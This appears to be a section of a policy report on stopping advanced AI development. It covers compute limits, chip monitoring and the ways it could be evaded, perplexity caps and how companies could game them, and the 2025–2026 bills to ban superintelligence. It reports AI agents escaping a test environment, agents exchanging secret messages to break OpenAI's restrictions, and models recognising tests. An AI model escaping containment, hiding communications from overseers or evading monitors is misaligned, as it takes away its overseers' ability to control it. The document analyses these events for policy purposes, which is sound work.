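After a little more than four years, the run would need less than 10^22 FLOP and would no longer be monitored. Governments could lower the limits each year, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually inspect ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues think such inspections might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

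The table probably overstates how fast this decline would be for small clusters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help little, or do harm, in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. If the computation needed only halved each year, 16 chips would still take about eight weeks after five years of progress. Governments would have more time, but the computation needed would still be falling.

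### Restricting research

For this reason, the draft also restricts research on more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons for doing so in this case. The first is the steady progress shown in the table.

The second is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments can see gradual improvement coming and adjust the limits, but a jump might make the limits obsolete before the council met.

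The third is that somebody might invent a completely different kind of AI that needs few chips, in which case counting chips would do little good. The draft defines AI broadly partly because a ban on one method would encourage researchers to look for another.

To enforce the research rules, governments would interview scientists, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which is fewer than the number Sotos counted in genetics. Inspectors would also check the training runs they monitored for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. The rules would exempt AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars.

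Research is still the hardest part of the agreement to check. A scientist can think about a new method anywhere and test it on a small scale without approval. But if Davidson is right about scale, small tests will often fail to show which methods matter, and a large test would need chips that inspectors watch. The limits on chips would then slow secret research as well as secret training.

AI systems could make the count of human experts less useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to do more of the work of improving training methods, so progress could speed up without larger training runs, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The draft lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that if a permitted model could do much of a researcher's work, governments would have to control what people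 used it for. This is one of their reasons for wanting to stop before anyone builds such a system.

### Hidden, scattered and copied

The five-year calculation is for someone with only 16 chips. Ten thousand chips would do the same work in about three days. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s and governments found 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough to supply ten groups with 10,000 each. This is why the draft requires locating the existing stock. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

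The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Those controls restrict sales but don't stop buyers from hiding chips, so an agreement that allowed inspections inside China should catch more of them. A secret data centre with 10,000 chips would also draw more than 10 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from a utility company but may be easier to hide for a state that owns the utility.

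Someone could also spread a training run over many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 chips would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they worked together perfectly, but in practice they would take longer because the sites have to keep exchanging large amounts of data over slow, ordinary internet connections. The draft would make this illegal by treating cooperating sites as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that the sites were cooperating. Improvements in this kind of training would weaken the draft more than a few smuggled chips would.

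A country can also obtain AI abilities without discovering how to produce them. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its models this way. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

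Like spying on the Manhattan Project, distillation lets others catch up cheaply, and the queries can look like ordinary use of a chatbot. But a copied model is seldom much better than the original, so if the leading companies stopped, distillation would help their rivals reach their level but do little to take them further. It therefore undermines a pause by one country more than a pause by all of them, because the country that paused alone would see its lead shrink faster.

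The most recent difficulty is that some of the leading companies' capable models can fall below a compute threshold. McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including the later stages of training, and some took considerably less. Anthropic had accepted 10^26 as a starting point for regulation when it supported a California safety law, but since June it has recommended 10^25 because the higher figure misses some capable models.

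backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for treaties that depend on checking computation. One proposal, known as Plan A, assumed that researchers could safely publish better methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If leading models need less computation than outsiders believed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. A reply points out that McCandlish was speaking of most of the models, so the very strongest may have used more.

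The draft agreement still leaves some margin, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 500 years on 16 chips. If nobody stopped the research and the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, an equivalent run would take about eight months after six years.

### A limit on measured ability

A developer who found a way to reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation could stay under a limit on FLOP, but would still run into a limit on ability. It is difficult, though, to find a measure of ability that is hard to cheat and applies to every company.

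Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one on 22 November. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities q₁, q₂, … qₙ, then

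log-perplexity = −(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₙ) / n.

A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text.

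According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of the proposal, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

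He also expects models at that level to recognise tests more often, and today's main methods of checking their intentions to work less well. He therefore wants companies to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Like the draft agreement, the proposal is a moratorium with a condition for ending it, but companies would adopt it voluntarily.

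On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They said OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment.

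In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the essay, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair for now, since a company cannot break a limit that has no number. But OpenAI published its own scores, which give competitors useful information and everyone else a basis for setting a numerical limit.

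### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) released the company's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. This teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems but leaves its pretraining score unchanged. A limit on that score would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

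Perplexity can miss large gains in a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better on perplexity than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. If the 2023 pause letter had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" by perplexity, companies could have made most of the progress of those years without exceeding that limit.

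In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure this gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models (range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, since a cap would encourage companies to put more effort into the later stages of training.

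Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because the formula divides by the number of tokens and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −100 for both. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first model scores 1.00 and the second 0.77. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit than they are. An outside body could solve this fairly easily by keeping a secret collection of texts, testing every model on it and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens.

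Cheating is harder to prevent, because a company would want its model to look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss something subtler unless they could read the training code and data and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Honest changes to training methods could also make the scores hard to interpret.

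*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) raises a more theoretical doubt. It proves that if a transformer of a certain kind predicts even one text accurately and confidently, there must be another text on which it has very low perplexity but still makes a mistake. It also shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models. This would matter a good deal to someone choosing a model for an important task, but less for a limit, which needs the score to track ability only on average over a very large body of text.

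Kaplan points out, as do Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, that companies could keep looking for better training methods while the limit held. If a company then broke the agreement, or the limit rose, it could use them all at once and make up much of the lost ground. Someone might also steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too, as the draft agreement of 2025 would. They still favour a cap on perplexity without limits on research, provided that a reasonable outside body judges compliance, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare.

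Measuring perplexity could not replace monitoring chips, because an auditor would need access to the model, which a secret project would not provide. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre even if its owner does not cooperate. A treaty could monitor chips to find developers, and use perplexity and other tests to decide when they had to stop.

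## The fight over banning superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". By September 2026, legislators in Washington and London had introduced bills that would make building superintelligence a crime.

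### The statement and the poll

The statement's signatories disagree about most other things. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed it, and so did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) also lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI and Prince Harry. Hundreds of public figures signed, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

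Such a broad coalition could help a prohibition last for decades, through changes of government. Its breadth is weaker as evidence of the danger, because most of the famous signatories have no special knowledge of AI.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it could cause human extinction. In practice it would work much like a ban, since nobody could build superintelligence until the conditions were met. The statement also doesn't name anyone to decide when they have been met. A broad scientific consensus may be a long way off, since even the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, disagree about the danger. Hinton and Bengio shared it with Yann LeCun, who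 thinks fear of superintelligence is premature.

The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the statement. It found that 5% supported the current unregulated development, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to develop superintelligence first. The 64% figure is more relevant, but it deserves some caution because the group that published it was campaigning for the prohibition.

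### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages while working to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also point out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, promises the bill would replace with a legal duty.

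Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), used a wider definition. It included systems that only matched human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so.

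The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, the figure Anthropic now recommends for regulation. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly adopting weak rules.

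After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad.

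People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in a Congress controlled by Republicans. Some employees of the companies it would restrict have endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer thinks the most likely result of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

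### Whether the bill would outlaw today's AI

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can equal human reasoning. This raises the question of whether companies have already built what the bill would ban.

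Under the first definition, whether a system qualifies depends on which humans it has to beat. Suppose a model does better than an average adult at 80 out of 100 kinds of mental work, but better than the best specialist at only 15. It beats human performance in most tasks by the first comparison but not by the second. The best models of late 2026 probably outperform an average adult at most work that people can do in writing. They have produced major results in mathematics, but they do not yet beat the leading experts in most fields. A court would have to choose a standard, and companies would not know in advance which one it would choose.

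No system is known to meet the second definition, the ability to carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. But the bill also has a much lower threshold, forbidding anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several of these traits, including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

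The first trait on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say in their own press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. They also say the models can get round restrictions and hack into computers, which is another listed trait. If the sponsors are right about the technology, their bill would outlaw existing products, and prosecutors could charge people who broke the law recklessly as well as those who meant to break it.

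This reading makes the pause less important than it sounds. A company whose model had one of the traits could not resume work as soon as the department was ready, because the separate ban on that trait would still apply. It would first have to remove the trait, and nobody has a reliable way to ensure that a capable model never deceives anyone.

Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. That would be a strong objection to most laws, but it is weaker here because, if one superintelligence could cause an irreversible disaster, a law that waited for the harm would come too late. However, "could lead to" has no clear limit, since almost any improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence, including those that make current systems easier to control.

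### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill on 8 September that would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's own draft, defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state.

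| Proposal | Superintelligence means AI that | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025 | could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | None |
| Sanders and Casar bill | beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | 20 years |
| ControlAI's draft | could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | Life |

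These definitions would cover different systems. A system that reasoned better than any scientist but could not act on its own might count as superintelligence under the American bill but not under the British draft. A system that was excellent at breaking into government computers but poor at most other things might count only under the British draft.

The draft would make it a crime to try to develop superintelligence or to recklessly disregard the risk of developing it. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary safety code would be a defence. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally have to order the forfeited model destroyed.

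Like the American bill, the draft tries to stop developers early. It lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. Each counts only if the AI can do it without meaningful human direction. Deliberately making a model materially better at one of these skills, or working to automate AI research, would count as helping to develop superintelligence, a crime punishable by up to life in prison. A company that trained an AI agent to find weaknesses in software so that engineers could repair them might therefore commit this crime.

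On 11 September more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement and build a "coalition of the willing".

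The government refused, saying that the bill was not the right approach. It left open narrower measures against particular national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November. Bills like Sobel's seldom get that far, because they wait behind other backbench bills for a few hours of debate on Fridays. At the end of November the government was still putting international principles ahead of any British AI law.

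A British ban would also do little by itself to stop companies elsewhere. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, concedes in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that Britain cannot solve the problem alone, but wants it to forbid superintelligence at home first and then recruit other states. The United States took a similar first step when it gave up biological weapons before a treaty banned them. Many countries followed, but the Soviet Union, the most important of them, secretly kept its weapons programme.

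### Miotti's case for a ban

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI and drafted the 2023 treaty, made the fullest case for these bills in Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay published in June. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The leading companies are trying to build superintelligence. It would pursue objectives of its own and could overpower any country's armed forces.
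2. Developers do not understand the systems they have now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the share they understand at perhaps 3%, and abilities are growing much faster than the research on controlling them.
3. If one company did learn to control superintelligence, another company or country could still build one that nobody controlled.
4. No country therefore gains if anyone builds it, including itself.
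5. Governments can enforce a ban, because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and mostly to designs by Nvidia.
6. Large data centres use as much power as small cities, and satellites can see them. The Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from freely available images.
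7. Better methods and smaller chips may make this kind of monitoring impossible within a few years.
8. Governments should therefore ban superintelligence at home, agree to ban it everywhere, and use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against anyone who continues.

Most of this depends on step 4. Trump holds the opposite view and told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government that believes it can control the system has much to gain from winning the race and will see the agreement as a trap, while one that believes nobody can control it has no reason to race. In the game Roussel and colleagues studied, a state that feared catastrophe enough did best by pausing, whatever its rival did. Miotti's essay is meant to create that fear, so its success depends more on persuading leaders of steps 1 and 2 than on the details of inspection.

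The steps on enforcement are stronger, at least within one country. Miotti notes that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic had to disable both. A government that can force a company to disable a model already on the market can probably stop a known company from training a bigger model. Stopping a hidden project is harder, for the same reasons that secret chips are hard to find.

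Miotti answers doubts about cooperation by pointing out that many people also despaired of controlling nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945. This is poor evidence that a ban on building a technology would work, because ten countries built nuclear weapons, and fear of retaliation may have done more than any treaty to prevent their use. Miotti says superintelligence would endanger the country that possessed it, so that kind of deterrence would not help.

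The later essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), appeared on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. It urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The word "another" implies that there have already been warnings, and the escaped agents at OpenAI are a reasonable example. A worse accident would make a ban more popular, but the first accident involving a superintelligence might leave no chance to pass one, and there is no guarantee that a smaller disaster would come first.

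### Rivals and secret programmes

Casar said some people in the technology industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The 2025 draft agreement estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up with a paused United States in about six months. If China kept going, an American ban would therefore delay superintelligence by only about that long, or perhaps somewhat longer because Chinese companies could no longer learn from new American models.

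Sanders replied that President Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and said, "I think we can do that again now." The comparison supports an agreement but not a ban by one country, because the treaty, signed in 1987, obliged both sides to destroy missiles and let each inspect the other. The United States did not scrap its missiles first. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for something closer to that treaty, a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

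Chinese positions on AI leave some room for such a deal. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Earlier that year, at a meeting in Beijing, Chinese scientists including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, joined Bengio in proposing that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Neither is a promise to stop, since the agreement concerns only one use of AI and the scientists can't bind their government. But the scientists' proposal overlaps heavily with the American and British rules on automated AI research, so negotiators could start there.

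A secret programme inside a democracy would risk exposure by its own staff, because it would need people who know how to train the most advanced models, and some of them publicly support a ban. The Soviet biological programme stayed hidden for years partly because its staff lived in a closed society and believed the Americans were doing the same work. An AI company in California would find it harder to keep hundreds of employees quiet about a project that some of them thought might kill their families. The risk of leaks is a weaker safeguard in a state that can imprison its scientists, and it will weaken everywhere if AI systems come to do most of the research.

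### Whether a ban is premature

LeCun has compared regulating superintelligence now with banning jet engines in 1920, before anyone had built one. Engineers made jet travel safe by building engines, studying their failures and fixing the faults. Regulators in 1920 could not have anticipated those faults, and their rules might have kept engineers from discovering them.

Defenders of a ban answer that an engine failure kills at most a few hundred people, and the engineers survive to investigate it. If the first failure of a superintelligence could kill everyone, the method that worked for jets would not work for AI. The comparison also makes superintelligence seem further away than many in the field now think. Bengio has said AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years".

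LeCun's objection is stronger against some parts of the bills than others. If superintelligence is decades away, a ban on superintelligence alone would impose almost no burden until then, because nobody could break it. The pause and the rules on precursor traits would impose burdens immediately. A critic who thinks the danger is remote should mainly oppose those parts, while someone who thinks it is close will see them as the parts that would prevent it.

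### Ball's objection to the conditions

The 2025 statement would lift its prohibition on superintelligence once scientists agreed that the work was safe. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that scientists would need a system to study before they could prove this, so somebody would have to build one in an officially approved institution. In his view, a group of governments would then control the most powerful technology ever made, along with the armies and police they already have. He calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

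The objection is strongest if scientists can learn about superintelligence only by testing one. But they often judge a danger before creating it. In 1942, physicists calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, years before anyone set one off. Researchers might likewise develop a theory of how AI systems form goals and test it on weaker systems. The theory might still fail once a system became more capable than any they had tested, much as the calculations for the Castle Bravo test failed.

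Ball's argument does not apply in the same way to the Sanders bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and so has no safety condition to satisfy. The ban would also rule out any benefits a safe superintelligence might bring.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Supporters of a ban say that people can keep most of what they want from AI. Casar spoke of "medical breakthroughs" and said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the Future of Life Institute favours controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. This is convincing for a program that predicts how a drug will bind to a protein, but less so for general models, which many scientists now use at every stage of their work. A model that can design an experiment, write the software for it and interpret the results can probably do the same for AI research, which both the American bill and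 the British draft treat as a warning sign. A ban may therefore forbid the same models that scientists find useful, a problem that also arises with stimulants and growth hormone.

The loss from a ban would also depend on what happens to existing models. If people could keep them, scientists would keep their present tools and lose only future improvements. If the rules on precursor traits applied to existing models, as they would according to Reason, the loss would begin on the first day. If Bostrom is right to compare superintelligence with risky surgery, people who are now old or ill would lose even more, provided the surgery has a fair chance of success.

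Licensing AI would also give the government considerable power. Under the American bill, one department could decide which companies may build advanced systems. Companies that already have lawyers, data centres and political connections in Washington would be best placed to get charters. Under ControlAI's draft, designated suppliers of computing power would have to record their customers and what those customers used it for, as far as the supplier knew. Any supplier would have to report customers it suspected of breaking the law.

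The draft includes some protection against abuse. The government could use the information only to enforce the act, and would need Parliament's approval to add to the list of precursor skills. It would also have to explain at least every six months why its precautions were no stricter than the danger required. Casar defended regulation more bluntly, saying that no other industry may set its own limits according to how much risk it will tolerate. A few companies already hold a great deal of power over AI, and would hold far more if one of them controlled a superintelligence. Power would therefore be concentrated with or without regulation, but voters can at least remove a government. This argument is stronger for Britain and the United States than for a worldwide scheme that includes countries without free elections.

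### A slower race or a promise of control

Some people who share these fears do not want an outright ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

The AI Futures Project's plan of July 2026, which would delay superintelligence until about 2040, is the most developed of these alternatives. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. Larsen told Axios that the final stretch of development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", whereas on the present course it might take only one year. A longer transition would give slow institutions more time to respond. A regulator that needs six months to test a new kind of system and write rules for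 it would use up half of a one-year transition, but only a twentieth of a ten-year one.

A slowdown partly answers Ball, since researchers could study each stage before companies moved to the next. It also leaves companies something legal to build and sell, so they would have less reason to cheat. But it needs the same inspectors as a ban, and their job would be harder because they would have to distinguish permitted progress from progress that was too fast. Anyone who agrees with Miotti that no technical solution is in sight would also object that a slowdown still ends in superintelligence.

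Casar has considered a narrower ban. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The next day Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and later said that a "skinny bill" on this alone might attract Republicans. Such a bill would target the process most likely to put AI progress beyond human control. It would have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the Sanders bill uses only once and does not define. Engineers already use AI to write code for the next model, so the definition would have to specify how much AI help is allowed.

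The British government has chosen a commitment weaker than a ban, which more countries might accept. On 30 November Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, set out his proposal for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses. Britain would promote the compact through its G20 presidency. The members of Parliament who wrote to Burnham in September had asked him to use the same presidency to seek a ban.

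Almost any government could sign a promise to keep control of AI, even one racing to build superintelligence, if it believed it could control the result. The promise would restrain nobody until the signatories agreed on what control means and who checks it. Independent checks could be more valuable than the promise. If inspectors had regular access to the leading laboratories, governments would learn how close the companies were to superintelligence, and would have some of the people and methods needed if they later decided to ban it.
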